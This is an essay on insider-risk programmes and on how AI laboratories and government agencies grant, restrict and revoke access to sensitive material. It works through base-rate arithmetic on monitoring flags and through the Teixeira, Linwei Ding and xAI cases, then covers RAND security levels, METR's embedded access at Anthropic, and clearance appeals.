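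An insider-risk programme covers the period between vetting and discipline, when someone has a reason to worry about a person the organisation already trusts but nobody has established misconduct. This period is very important. Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders became harmful only after they had joined, so better vetting at hiring would have found little to object to.

Disciplinary processes can also delay a security response. The DEA's misconduct office kept Grant Stentsen's case from the security office for more than a year while it considered whether and how to discipline him. An insider-risk programme would have checked what he could still access and whether he should keep that access.

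### The American government's model

Executive Order 13587, which President Obama signed in October 2011, requires federal agencies that use classified networks to run insider-threat programmes. It followed the WikiLeaks disclosures, in which Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, copied hundreds of thousands of government documents from networks she was cleared to use.

National minimum standards followed in November 2012. They require each agency to monitor what people do on classified networks, train employees to recognise and report warning signs, and name a senior official to run its programme. The programme's staff must be able to see records from personnel, security and other offices, which should prevent gaps like the one at the DEA. They must also manage the response centrally, so that one team knows what every office is doing about the same person. Companies that do classified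 work have had to run similar programmes since 2016.

Much of the information comes from employees. Security Executive Agent Directive 3 (SEAD 3), which took effect in June 2017, requires people with clearances to report certain events in their own lives, including arrests, bankruptcy, private foreign travel and some foreign contacts. They must also report worrying behaviour by colleagues, such as unexplained wealth, drug misuse or unwillingness to follow security rules.

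Other warning signs come from *continuous vetting*, in which automated checks search criminal, financial and other records for as long as a person remains eligible, and send an alert when something new appears. This replaces the old system of a new investigation every five or ten years. The Defense Department announced in October 2021 that it had enrolled everyone it clears, roughly 3.6 million people. In 2024, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs the service, began adding federal staff in positions of public trust that don't require a clearance.

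Continuous vetting leaves gaps at an AI company. It covers Dana because she has a clearance, but not a colleague who has the same access to the company's weights and no clearance. The checks also depend on existing records, such as a court's record of a debt. Bank and court files wouldn't show that an engineer had started reading documents unrelated to her job.

### From an alert to a change in access

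Suppose Dana's suspension began five weeks earlier, when an automated check found a court judgment for $40,000 against a woman with her name. An analyst first has to check whether the woman is Dana and, if so, whether Dana has already reported the debt. If the match is wrong, the analyst should close the alert.

The alert correctly matches Dana to a debt she hadn't reported. The analyst can pass the alert on but can't change her access. When an investigator asks about the debt, Dana says she guaranteed a loan for her brother and never saw the court papers. A trained adjudicator weighs her answer under the national guidelines. He may accept it, ask for evidence of a repayment plan, or recommend suspension. Only an official with authority over her eligibility can order the suspension, as the DEA learned.

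Other people have narrower powers that they can use sooner. Whoever holds the contract's files can decide that Dana doesn't need them this month. In the Defense Department, a commander can suspend a person's local access while the officials who control eligibility consider the case. Dana's company can restrict access to anything it owns without asking anyone, if it knows of a reason to.

These powers allow a range of responses between doing nothing and suspending the clearance.

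| Response | What changes for the person | Who can usually order it |
|---|---|---|
| Closer review | Nothing. Someone examines past and current activity | The insider-risk team, within limits set by lawyers |
| Narrower access | Files outside the current task close | A supervisor or whoever holds the material |
| Loss of copying or administrator rights | The person can read and work, but can't export files or change permissions | The owner of the system |
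| Temporary removal | Access to a project or system stops for a fixed period | A commander, senior manager or company security chief |
| Suspension of eligibility | All classified access stops | Only an official with authority over clearances |

The right response depends on the material as well as the suspicion. An unexplained debt is weak evidence that Dana will copy model weights, but removing her ability to export them would barely affect her work if she runs experiments on a guarded server. An engineer whose job is to move models between data centres could not work at all under the same restriction.

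Every response except suspension needs an end date and a named person who must decide what happens on that date. Otherwise, a restriction can easily be forgotten and left in place, which punishes the person under suspicion without a finding against her. She is the only one who would notice, and she may not want to draw attention to herself.

### Why most flags point at innocent people

It may seem safest to let software remove access whenever it detects a warning sign. The difficulty is that very few people steal.

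Suppose that 2,000 people have access to a laboratory's research and two of them intend to take it. A monitoring system flags 80% of the people who intend theft and 2% of those who don't. These rates are invented, and probably generous to the system. The expected numbers are:

correct flags = 0.80 × 2 = 1.6

false flags = 0.02 × 1,998 ≈ 40

The system flags about 42 people, and on average fewer than two of them are thieves. A flagged person has roughly a 4% chance (about 1 in 26) of being a thief. There is also a 36% chance that the system misses at least one of the two thieves, assuming it catches or misses each independently.

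Automatic removal would take access away from about 40 innocent researchers to stop one or two guilty ones. If the system ran every month and its monthly errors were independent, it would flag about 430 of the 1,998 innocent people at least once in a year. Managers would soon start restoring access without reviewing each case, which is worse than having no system, because a real thief would regain access along with everyone else.

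Cutting the false-alarm rate improves the accuracy of flags far more than catching more thieves does. Even if the system caught both thieves, fewer than 5% of its flags would be correct. If it still caught 80% of thieves but wrongly flagged only 0.2% of innocent people, about 29% of its flags would be correct. A second check can have a similar effect. If it has the same error rates as the first and uses separate evidence, both checks flag only about two people, and 62% of those flags are correct. However, the two checks together catch only 64% of thieves, and the benefit disappears if the second check uses the same log as the first.

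Nobody knows how many insiders intend theft. Martin and Mercer write that security practitioners are still struggling to find valid and reliable predictors of insider risk, and that organisations tend to underestimate it because capable insiders hide. If 20 of the 2,000 people intended theft, about 29% of the original system's warnings would be correct. A laboratory that assumes it has two would-be thieves when it has 20 will dismiss too many correct warnings.

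### The case for acting on weak evidence

A 4% chance of guilt is far too low to dismiss someone, but it can be enough to restrict what she can copy for two weeks. Let p be the chance that the person intends theft, L the loss if she succeeds, r the share of that loss the restriction would prevent on average, and c the cost of restricting an innocent person. The restriction is worthwhile when:

p × r × L > (1 − p) × c

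Suppose the theft would cost $10 million, a restriction would prevent half of that loss, and two weeks of disrupted work would cost $20,000. The restriction pays for itself if p is above about 0.4%, and the flagged person's p is nearly ten times that. Restricting all 42 people would cost the laboratory about $800,000 in disruption to innocent researchers and save about $8 million in expected losses. If the material were worth only $100,000, p would have to exceed 29%, and the laboratory should leave the person's access unchanged while it asks questions.

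If the possible loss is large enough, this arithmetic alone would also justify dismissing all 42 people, which is too severe. Each response should instead be compared with the next milder one. If a block on copying already prevents most of the loss while investigators check the story, dismissal adds little protection and a great deal of harm.

The formula also leaves out harms that are hard to quantify. SEAD 3 depends on people reporting their own debts and foreign contacts, and fewer will do so if every report loses them their access. Flags based on foreign travel mostly affect people with families abroad, and AI laboratories employ many such people. A manager can also use a "security concern" to isolate an employee who has complained about the company. Written reasons and an outside reviewer would make that harder, as they would have at the DEA.

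I think these objections are good reasons to keep restrictions short and to start with the ones a person barely notices.

### Jack Teixeira and the fear of overreaction

Jack Teixeira was a 21-year-old member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard who maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit on Cape Cod. His job came with a Top Secret clearance, which he used to read intelligence reports he did not need for his work, including some on the war in Ukraine. He shared them on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. The FBI arrested him in April 2023. He pleaded guilty in March 2024, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison that November.

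Teixeira's unit had noticed that he was reading classified intelligence, but not that he was sharing it. In September 2022, someone saw him taking notes on classified intelligence, and his supervisors told him to stop. In October, he asked unusually detailed questions at an intelligence briefing, and they ordered him to stop looking into intelligence that his job didn't require. In late January 2023, a sergeant saw him viewing it again. Unit members wrote memoranda about these incidents, but he kept his clearance and his account on the classified network until his arrest.

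In findings released in December 2023, the Air Force inspector general concluded that a few people in the unit knew most of this and deliberately withheld the full details from security officials. Some feared the officials would "overreact". The inspector general thought a proper report would probably have led to restrictions on Teixeira's access and shortened the leak by several months. According to the Air Force statement quoted by Stars and Stripes (2023), the investigation found no evidence that his supervisors knew about the disclosures themselves.

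The supervisors saw a real problem but misjudged its size. They took him for a keen young airman who read too much, which wasn't a stupid guess, since most people who read outside their job are curious or bored. But they didn't need to know his motive to limit his access. They could have blocked the intelligence sites and left him the accounts he needed for maintenance, which would hardly have affected an innocent technician. Instead they gave him orders, which didn't change what he could open on his computer.

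The inspector general found that Teixeira's unit gave technical staff intelligence briefings to help them understand the purpose of their work, and that the briefings contained more information than the staff needed. As a result, a colleague who saw Teixeira reading an intelligence report couldn't easily tell whether he was allowed to.

The best argument for graded responses is probably that people may not report a warning sign if they fear an overreaction. A sergeant who believes that a report will end a young man's career may speak to him privately instead. He has less reason to hesitate if he expects the report to lead to a review of the logs and perhaps the loss of a few permissions. This is a guess about human behaviour, and it can't be tested with this case.

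The unit faced much larger consequences than an early restriction would have caused. MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023) reports that those disciplined for dereliction of duty ranged from sergeants to colonels, and that the wing's commander lost his post. The Air Force also reassigned the intelligence group's mission to other units.

### Linwei Ding at Google

The best documented case at an AI developer is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) gives this sequence:

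| Date | Event, according to prosecutors |
|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023 | Ding uploads more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account |
| 2 December 2023 | He uploads more files to a second personal account while in China |
| 8 December 2023 | Google, having detected the December upload, questions him, and he signs a statement that he has deleted everything |
| 14 December 2023 | He books a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January |
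| 26 December 2023 | He resigns and gives 5 January as his last day |
| 29 December 2023 | Google learns that he presented himself as a Chinese start-up's chief executive, suspends his network access and locks his laptop |
| 4 January 2024 | Google collects his laptop and mobile device from his home |
| 6 January 2024 | The FBI searches his home |

Google acted quickly once it had decided to, suspending his network access and locking the laptop on or about the day it learned of the start-up. By then, 21 days had passed since Google questioned him, and 587 since the first upload. Measuring the exposure window from Google's decision to act would leave out that time and make the case look like a success.

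When Ding spoke to the investigator on 8 December, Google had detected one upload. He said that he wanted the files as evidence of his own work and had no plans to leave, which many honest engineers might also say. The indictment describes no change to his access between that conversation and 29 December.

Suspending him on 8 December wouldn't have protected the 1,000 files, which had been in his personal account since May. Google discovered those uploads when it searched his past network activity after suspending him. The same search three weeks earlier would presumably have found them too, and shown that his signed statement left out most of what he had taken. This is easy to see in hindsight, but searching existing logs takes nothing away from an innocent employee, so it's the response a company should be quickest to use.

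Removing Ding's access at Google also couldn't stop him from using copies stored outside the company. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* relays a Justice Department statement that Ding downloaded the material to his own computer less than two weeks before he left. By that account, he downloaded it after signing the 8 December statement. He didn't need his Google network account to do so, because the files were already in one of his personal accounts. The FBI obtained a warrant for the contents of both personal accounts and searched them on 13 January.

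Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft involving more than 500 files, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* announced in March 2024. The 2025 indictment raised this to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. A jury convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026, according to the department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*.

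That headline is now out of date, because Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes his order, which held that the evidence couldn't prove that, during the main period of copying, Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The seven theft convictions stand. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release.

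Prosecutors therefore proved in court that Ding stole trade secrets, but not that he meant to help the Chinese government. The dates on which Google noticed, questioned and suspended him come from the indictment. The verdict doesn't confirm each date, because the jury didn't have to decide how well Google responded.

### Xuechen Li at xAI

The evidence is much weaker in the case of Xuechen Li, a former engineer at xAI, which develops the Grok models. xAI sued him in federal court in California in August 2025, and a civil complaint gives one side's account.

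xAI alleges that Li copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage of his own on 25 July 2025, after accepting a job at its competitor OpenAI. He resigned on 28 July. xAI says it discovered the copying on 11 August, when it reviewed its security logs, and that Li admitted at a meeting a few days later to having taken files. It also says that it later found material he hadn't told it about.

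In early September, the judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Such an order protects the company suing him while the case goes on. It isn't a finding that Li stole anything, and the allegations about what he took and why remain unproven.

If xAI's dates are right, the employee resigned three days after copying the files, and the company took 17 days to notice the copying. Closing his accounts the moment he resigned would have been too late to protect these files. Only a limit on copying, or an alert that somebody read immediately, could have helped.

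### Resignation as a warning sign

Both men resigned, and a flagged person is more likely to be guilty if they have just resigned. The monitoring system in the earlier example is 40 times as likely to flag a thief as an innocent person (80% against 2%). Among all 2,000 people, a flag raised the chance of guilt from 0.1% to only about 4%. If one in 50 people who resign takes something with them, the same flag on someone who has just resigned means a 45% chance of guilt. The one in 50 is an assumption, but a laboratory would be very unusual if theft were no more common among people leaving than among everyone else.

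A company can therefore justify stronger restrictions on a flagged employee who is leaving than on one who is staying, and it can review every departing employee's past activity without accusing anyone. How far back it looks makes a large difference. A review of the 30 days before resignation would have covered the copying that xAI alleges and Ding's December upload. Google would have had to look back 238 days to find the last of Ding's main series of uploads, and 584 days to find the first.

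## How AI laboratories grant and remove access

The Google and xAI cases, each about a single engineer, became public through court papers. How laboratories routinely grant and remove access is harder to see from outside. Some of what is known comes from the companies' own statements, and some from unnamed staff who spoke to reporters. The most detailed material comes from outside researchers, but it describes what a laboratory would need to do and is not evidence that any laboratory does it.

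### OpenAI's project tents

In July 2025, unnamed people close to OpenAI told the Financial Times that the company was developing its internal projects under a system called "tenting". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) relays their account that only people the company has formally admitted to a project, or "read into" it, may see its code and data or join conversations about it. OpenAI had used the system for o1, a model it developed in 2024. It had also reportedly tightened staff vetting, put fingerprint scanners on sensitive labs, cut some systems off from outside networks, and blocked internet connections from internal systems by default.

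Tenting gives employees a reason to check whether a colleague has access before they discuss a project with her. Most of Robert Malley's colleagues at the State Department had no such reason. An engineer who checks may learn that his colleague is no longer in the tent, but if he remembers her joining, he may not bother to check. A company that tells a team who has joined a project should therefore also tell it who has left.

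With fingerprint scanners, nobody has to recover a card when a person loses access. A former Energy Department employee walked back into a restricted area using a card that nobody had recovered. A fingerprint scanner still compares each finger with a list of enrolled people, so an administrator has to delete that person's entry.

The restrictions slowed some work down. One person told the Financial Times that at first "you either had everything or nothing", and that OpenAI later gave more people access to the specific things they needed. This is more convenient for researchers and exposes less than giving them everything, but it leaves more memberships to end. A researcher in five tents may have five project leads, each of whom must be told if the researcher is suspended.

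The Financial Times' sources described how people get into a tent, but SiliconANGLE's account doesn't cover how they leave one. OpenAI's own statement from that spring, *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025), is more general. It promises access controls, monitoring, encryption and zero-trust designs for future projects such as Stargate, the company's data-centre programme, but doesn't discuss insiders or departing staff. Both accounts are more than a year old, and the company's arrangements may have changed since.

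### RAND's five levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the most detailed public description of what a laboratory could do. Their framework extends RAND's 2024 study of model weights, which also set out five security levels. A company first meets a suitable level for its weights and then adds measures to protect its research insights. The two levels can differ. For example, a company that thinks spies mainly want its weights might protect them at level 4 and its insights at level 2.

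Each level is defined by the attackers it should stop, and includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main additions that affect who has access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Nondisclosure agreements that specifically cover research insights |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Sharing only with teams that need the material, and formal offboarding |
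| 3 | Criminal syndicates, disgruntled employees and industrial spies | Named authorisation lists that software enforces, and monitoring for unusual behaviour |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Two-person access to the most sensitive insights, and insider-risk surveillance |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Cleared or equivalently vetted staff, who work in only one of the top compartments |

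Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the framework descriptive and warn against treating it as a standard or a compliance checklist. It estimates what a company would probably need to stop a particular kind of attacker, and the company decides whether that protection is worth the cost. A laboratory that claims to be "at level 3" is therefore giving its own assessment, unless someone independent has checked.

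At level 2, the offboarding procedure covers contractors as well as staff, and includes "timely revocation" of their access to computer systems and buildings. The framework sets no time limit for this. It refers readers to NIST's controls on leavers (PS-4) and transfers (PS-5), but NIST also leaves the time limit to each organisation.

Level 2 is also not designed to stop a determined insider. Closing a departing employee's account promptly stops an outsider who has stolen the password from using it, but an employee who plans to take a training method can do so before the last day. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include an insider-threat programme because one knowledgeable employee can be enough to lose an insight, but they introduce it only at level 3. They think AI developers could probably begin on level 3 now. They also suppose that most of the leading developers might already have many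 of the lower-level measures, though they did not survey the laboratories.

At level 3, each compartment has an authorisation list of named people and what each may open. Someone has to approve every addition, removal and temporary exception. Changes to the list take effect automatically on every connected system, and the company regularly compares the list with the actual settings on its systems and doors.

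Reviewers have to compare the approved list with actual access name by name. Suppose the list for Dana's project has 12 names. Fourteen accounts can open the file store, because Tomas, who has left the project, still has access, and so does a service account that Dana set up. Twelve badges open the door, but one belongs to Tomas, and a new engineer's badge is missing. A reviewer who compares only the totals will correct the file store but miss that Tomas can still open the door.

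Automatic changes would have deactivated Tomas's account and badge together if somebody had taken him off the approved list. They can't help if nobody updates the list, or if the team keeps some of its results in a system that isn't connected. A mistaken removal at 9:00 could also lock the wrong researcher out of every connected system by 9:01. The company needs a quick way to reverse such mistakes, but reversals should require a second person's approval so that nobody can use them as Herman Whaley used his telephone call at the DEA.

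Level 4 adds surveillance of staff who handle the most important insights. A security team combines records of building entries, travel to high-risk places, unusual meetings, and the content and timing of messages, then reviews significant departures from a person's normal pattern. This would give investigators much more information than a single flag, but it would also flag many innocent people, as in the earlier example of 2,000 researchers.

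Another measure at level 4 is mandatory holidays and job rotation for people with powerful access. A colleague temporarily takes over their duties and may notice misuse they had hidden. This also helps the company find out if nobody else can run Dana's system, so it can train someone before a suspension. If it first learns this on the afternoon her clearance is suspended, a manager will be tempted to leave her account open.

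At level 5, only people cleared under one country's system, or vetted to an equivalent standard, may work with certain insights. The company would not routinely share those insights with foreign-national staff, would not allow remote work on them, and might require people to live at or beside the site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say laboratories may need government help to reach this level, and they advise companies that might want it to start planning early because construction and vetting can take years.

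#### One question at each level

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with a fictional researcher, Dr Chen, who works on choosing training data. She wants to know how the mix of data affects the efficiency of another team's secret training recipe.

With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop. At level 1, she reads it in the other team's repository, which any employee can open. At level 2, she asks her manager, who asks the other team's lead, and the lead sends a summary that answers her question without the recipe. At level 3, someone inside the recipe's compartment prepares the summary, and software logs the transfer and alerts the security team because it is the first between those two compartments. At level 4, two people must approve the transfer, and her copy carries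 a unique mark. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. An administrator passes on her request, a security officer reviews the answer, and two people carry it over on a storage device.

If the company suspended Chen the next morning, in the first two cases it would have to recover the entire recipe, and it might fail if she had understood it. From level 2 upwards, she would have only the summary. Most of that benefit comes from the first step, which takes a conversation between two managers. The higher levels mainly protect against people who would lie to get the recipe or break into the systems that hold it.

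### California's law and the European code

Governments have begun to regulate how laboratories protect unreleased models, but they mostly ask companies to describe or adopt controls without specifying how quickly those controls must work.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". The law therefore covers theft by an employee, but it leaves the choice of controls to the company and sets no deadline for ending a person's access. This provision covers weights but does not mention training methods.

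If a company promised in its framework to close every leaver's account within an hour, the law would require it to keep that promise. A cautious company may therefore be less willing to publish a specific deadline, even if it has an ambitious internal target.

The European Commission published the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its security chapter applies to models that pose systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, and requires signatories to plan for threats from insiders, among others. The measures include background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights. Companies should also explicitly authorise each person who needs such access and audit those permissions at least every six months. A signatory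 may use different measures that achieve the same goals.

The code has no deadline for removing access either. The six-month audit is useful for finding missed removals, but it is slow. If an administrator overlooks a removal at a random point between audits, the mistake will last three months on average before the next audit can catch it, and almost six months at worst. The authorisation lists in RAND's level 3 would be a better control for weights if the company checked them weekly.

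### Contractors, cloud providers and testers

Many people on a laboratory's access lists work for other organizations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list cloud companies that store research code, firms that run chat and code-sharing services, suppliers of security software that can read the codebase, and consultants with access to technical systems. As an example of the danger, they cite the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, in which attackers used credentials stolen from a subcontractor.

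A security tester who finds a way into a production server may not be on that server's access list, but will still know the route after the assignment ends. OpenAI said in 2025 that it worked with SpecterOps, which continuously runs simulated attacks on OpenAI's corporate, cloud and production systems. If SpecterOps dismissed a tester, OpenAI would need to know which of the weaknesses he found were still open and fix those first. Testers could also help check that access has been removed, for example by trying the badge and password of someone who left the week before.

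A laboratory's suppliers have suppliers of their own, including cloud providers. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, runs its evaluation platform on Amazon's cloud service. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* (2025) contains the opinion of an outside auditor who examined METR but not Amazon. According to the report, Amazon protects the buildings and destroys old equipment, and METR reads Amazon's own audit report once a year.

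A laboratory that gives METR an unreleased model to test is therefore relying on both organisations. If Amazon stops trusting a data-centre technician, neither the laboratory nor METR has a list with his name on it, and neither could realistically keep one. Where possible, it is better to encrypt material so that a supplier's staff can't read it even if they reach it. METR encrypts certain sensitive material in Google Workspace, Google's email and document service, so that only approved devices can decrypt it. This encryption doesn't cover the evaluation platform on Amazon's servers. It also protects less well against a consultant who has to read the material to do her job, so the laboratory has to track her by name.

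### METR's access to Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the information behind Anthropic's safety decisions is too sensitive to publish, so the company wants outsiders to see it and report their conclusions. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

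Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the six METR researchers as they would with colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The researchers will therefore learn some things through conversations and messages that no access list controls. When one of them leaves, Anthropic will have to collect that person's laptop and tell the staff who talk to them that they have left.

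METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier scheme. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. METR can too, but Anthropic may ask it to remove certain kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. METR may tell the public that it has removed something and whether it agrees with the removal.

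These rules limit what METR may publish. They don't show that Anthropic hides model architecture from the six evaluators, and a rule against publishing architecture details would have little purpose if the evaluators could never see any.

A separate project shows how valuable such knowledge can be. Before the embedded team began, Anthropic invited METR to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, estimates of how its models were progressing, and interviews with researchers, but it could redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

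Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing exactly what was driving the speedup could give others a roadmap for going faster. Anthropic can keep that evidence out of a published report, but the METR researchers who saw it would still know what it contained even if Anthropic closed their accounts.

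METR also works with other AI developers, so it has to keep one company's secrets away from people testing another's models. METR (2026) describes how it does this. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can use it or see its answers. They refer to it by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and call its developer "the playful-panda lab" even among themselves. They make a private copy of the analysis code for each evaluation. METR manages the membership of chat channels centrally, which should make it easier to remove someone from all of them.

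METR's staff also practise answering awkward questions without revealing which models they have seen. If an evaluator usually refuses to discuss this but tells a friend that she hasn't seen one particular model, the friend can guess that she has seen the next one she refuses to discuss. The title of a calendar event can also reveal a secret if it appears on the screen outside a meeting room. These precautions reduce how much each person knows, so METR and the laboratories have less to worry about when someone leaves.

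### When an outsider's own employer stops trusting them

METR's published policy requires its operations staff to remove a person's access to its evaluation platform within three days of ending their employment. METR also reviews everyone's access each quarter, which should catch removals that staff have missed. It describes these reviews as a backstop and says its ordinary process for granting and removing access handles the vast majority of changes.

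The three-day limit applies to METR's own platform, not to laptops, badges or accounts that belong to a laboratory. METR's February description of its security measures contains no rule about telling a laboratory when a staff member leaves or comes under suspicion, though its private agreements with laboratories may well contain one.

For example, a hypothetical evaluator named Lena works for an outside testing group and has a desk at Dana's company. On Friday afternoon, the testing group finds that she has been sending confidential test results to a friend. It suspends her and closes her accounts there by 5:00. Dana's company has no record of the suspension in its human resources system because Lena was never its employee, so her company laptop still works on Saturday. On Monday, a researcher at Dana's company who likes her explains the latest training method over coffee.

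Only Lena's employer can start the process at the company, so the agreement between them should require the employer to phone within, say, an hour of any suspension, dismissal or transfer. The IRS allowed its contractors' employers a full business day, which would have left Lena's laptop working all weekend. The call needn't include the reason, because the company only has to know to stop her access now. It can ask later whether it needs to investigate what she took.

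As a second safeguard, Lena's access could expire every Friday unless her employer confirms that she still needs it. If the employer forgot to call about a suspension, she would keep her access for at most a week, unless someone confirmed her name out of habit. Weekly confirmation would be tedious for thousands of contractors, but checking a list of six evaluators takes a minute.

The company has to tell Lena's employer about security problems too. If it discovers that Lena copied files from its servers, it can take back the laptop and the badge, but she may still have her employer's notes on the company's models, and she may be about to start testing a competitor's model. Her employer can't protect either company unless it hears about the copying.

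A laboratory could misuse its power to remove an evaluator. CNA reports that researchers were already worried about laboratories influencing independent reviews by controlling access to information. Suppose Lena, an evaluator, is about to publish a critical assessment, and the laboratory suspends her access over an unexplained security concern. Her employer can't tell whether the concern is real, and the public may never hear of the suspension.

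Making the company wait for her employer's consent would protect her independence, but a real thief could keep copying in the meantime. It would be better to let the company suspend her immediately, but require it to give her employer written reasons within a day or two and admit a replacement with the same access. The employer should also be free to say publicly that the company removed someone. These conditions would reduce what a dishonest company gains by removing a critic, while placing little burden on an honest one.

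### Measuring how well removal works

An outsider who wanted to judge a laboratory's access controls would need a few basic numbers:

- how many people can copy the weights of its newest model, including contractors and cloud staff
- how long it takes to close the last route after a suspension, a transfer and a resignation, in the typical case and in the worst one
- how many outdated permissions each review finds, and how long they had been open.

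Neither OpenAI's 2025 statement nor the press account of its tents includes these figures. Anthropic's announcement of six embedded evaluators gives the size of one small group of outsiders, but not the number of employees who can access the weights.

METR's three-day limit is more specific, but it is a target rather than a measured result. The auditor's Type 1 report covers only whether METR's controls were suitably designed on 1 August 2025. Testing whether staff met the deadline over the following months would require a Type 2 report. METR had about 30 staff at the time, so removing someone's access may involve one person working through a short checklist. A laboratory with thousands of staff and many more systems could adopt the same limit and miss it far more often.

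An embedded evaluator or outside auditor could check whether an AI company removes access on time, as inspectors general have done at government agencies. The auditor would list everyone who left, changed roles or lost the company's trust in the past year, find when each person's old access last worked, and look for any use of it after the decision to end it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Those auditors or evaluators could do this check if their remit covered security.

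A company has some reason to keep the results private. A spy who knew that only nine people could copy a model's weights would know how few people he had to identify. If he also knew that the company took a long time to remove access, he would know that people who had recently left were worth approaching. But an auditor could publish the number of people as a broad range, and wait to publish the removal times until the company had fixed the worst delays.

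## Where laboratory controls differ from a clearance system

A government agency that revokes a person's security clearance has to follow published rules, which may eventually give the person a formal way to contest the decision. An AI company can close the same person's account on its model weights servers without following published rules or offering a formal way to contest it.

| Point of comparison | Government clearance | Laboratory access |
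|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Trained officials with delegated authority | Managers, security staff and the owners of each system |
| Standard | Published national guidelines, which count any remaining doubt against the person | The company's own policies, which it need not publish |
| Information gathered | Credit, bank, travel and court records, interviews and sometimes a polygraph test | Commercial background checks, logs from work accounts and devices, and whatever staff agree to hand over |
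| Whether other employers learn | Agencies and contractors share clearance databases | No publicly known shared database, so news travels through references, lawsuits or the press |
| Foreign nationals | Not eligible, with narrow exceptions | Eligible, unless export controls or a contract rule them out |
| Legal penalties | Prison for unauthorised disclosure | Dismissal or a lawsuit, and prison if prosecutors prove theft of trade secrets |
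| Outside audit | Inspectors general and Congress | Mostly auditors whom the company invites, on terms it has agreed |
| Appeal | Written reasons, a reply and a review after denial or revocation | None by default, except through the courts |

The government can gather more information about cleared people than a company can about its employees, because cleared people agree to it. Under the 1995 order on access to classified information, they must let investigators see their financial, credit and foreign travel records for as long as they have access and for three years afterwards. A 1988 federal law bars most private employers from using lie detectors, except when investigating a specific loss such as industrial espionage. A company can search its own laptops, but it generally needs an employee's cooperation to search their personal phone.

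If Dana applies for classified work at another contractor, its security officer can look up her clearance and see that there is a problem. A rival laboratory that wants to hire her for ordinary research has no shared record to check for whether her company restricted her access. This protects an innocent researcher from an industry blacklist, but it lets a thief get a job at another laboratory.

The 1995 order reserves eligibility for US citizens. An agency can give a foreign expert limited access to a specific project, but only to information the United States would release to the expert's country, and only if investigators can check the past ten years of the expert's life. A company that voluntarily copied the citizens-only rule would probably break the law. Federal law generally forbids employers to turn away permanent residents or refugees because they aren't citizens, unless a law, regulation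 or government contract requires it.

The criminal law also treats the two kinds of secret differently. Prosecutors can convict someone of leaking classified defence information without showing that anyone profited. To convict someone of stealing trade secrets, they must prove that the person meant to give someone other than the owner an economic benefit, and knew or intended that this would harm the owner. An engineer who sells a training method to a competitor clearly meets that test. An engineer who publishes it because she thinks the public should know may not, though her employer could still sue her.

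### Appeals in government

The 1995 order requires an agency that denies or revokes someone's eligibility to explain why in writing, in as much detail as national security permits. If the person asks for the documents behind the decision, the agency has 30 days to supply those that public-records and privacy law would let the person see. The person may hire a lawyer, reply in writing, ask for a review, and appear in person before someone other than the investigators. Finally, the person can normally appeal in writing to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field.

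The head of the agency can withhold any of these steps by personally certifying that the step would reveal classified information and damage national security, and the person can't contest the certification. The courts offer little further recourse. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' dismissal appeals could not review the substance of a clearance decision.

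These procedures begin with a denial or revocation, so they don't help someone whose clearance remains suspended. An agency that wanted to punish an employee for reporting wrongdoing could therefore suspend the clearance and delay a decision.

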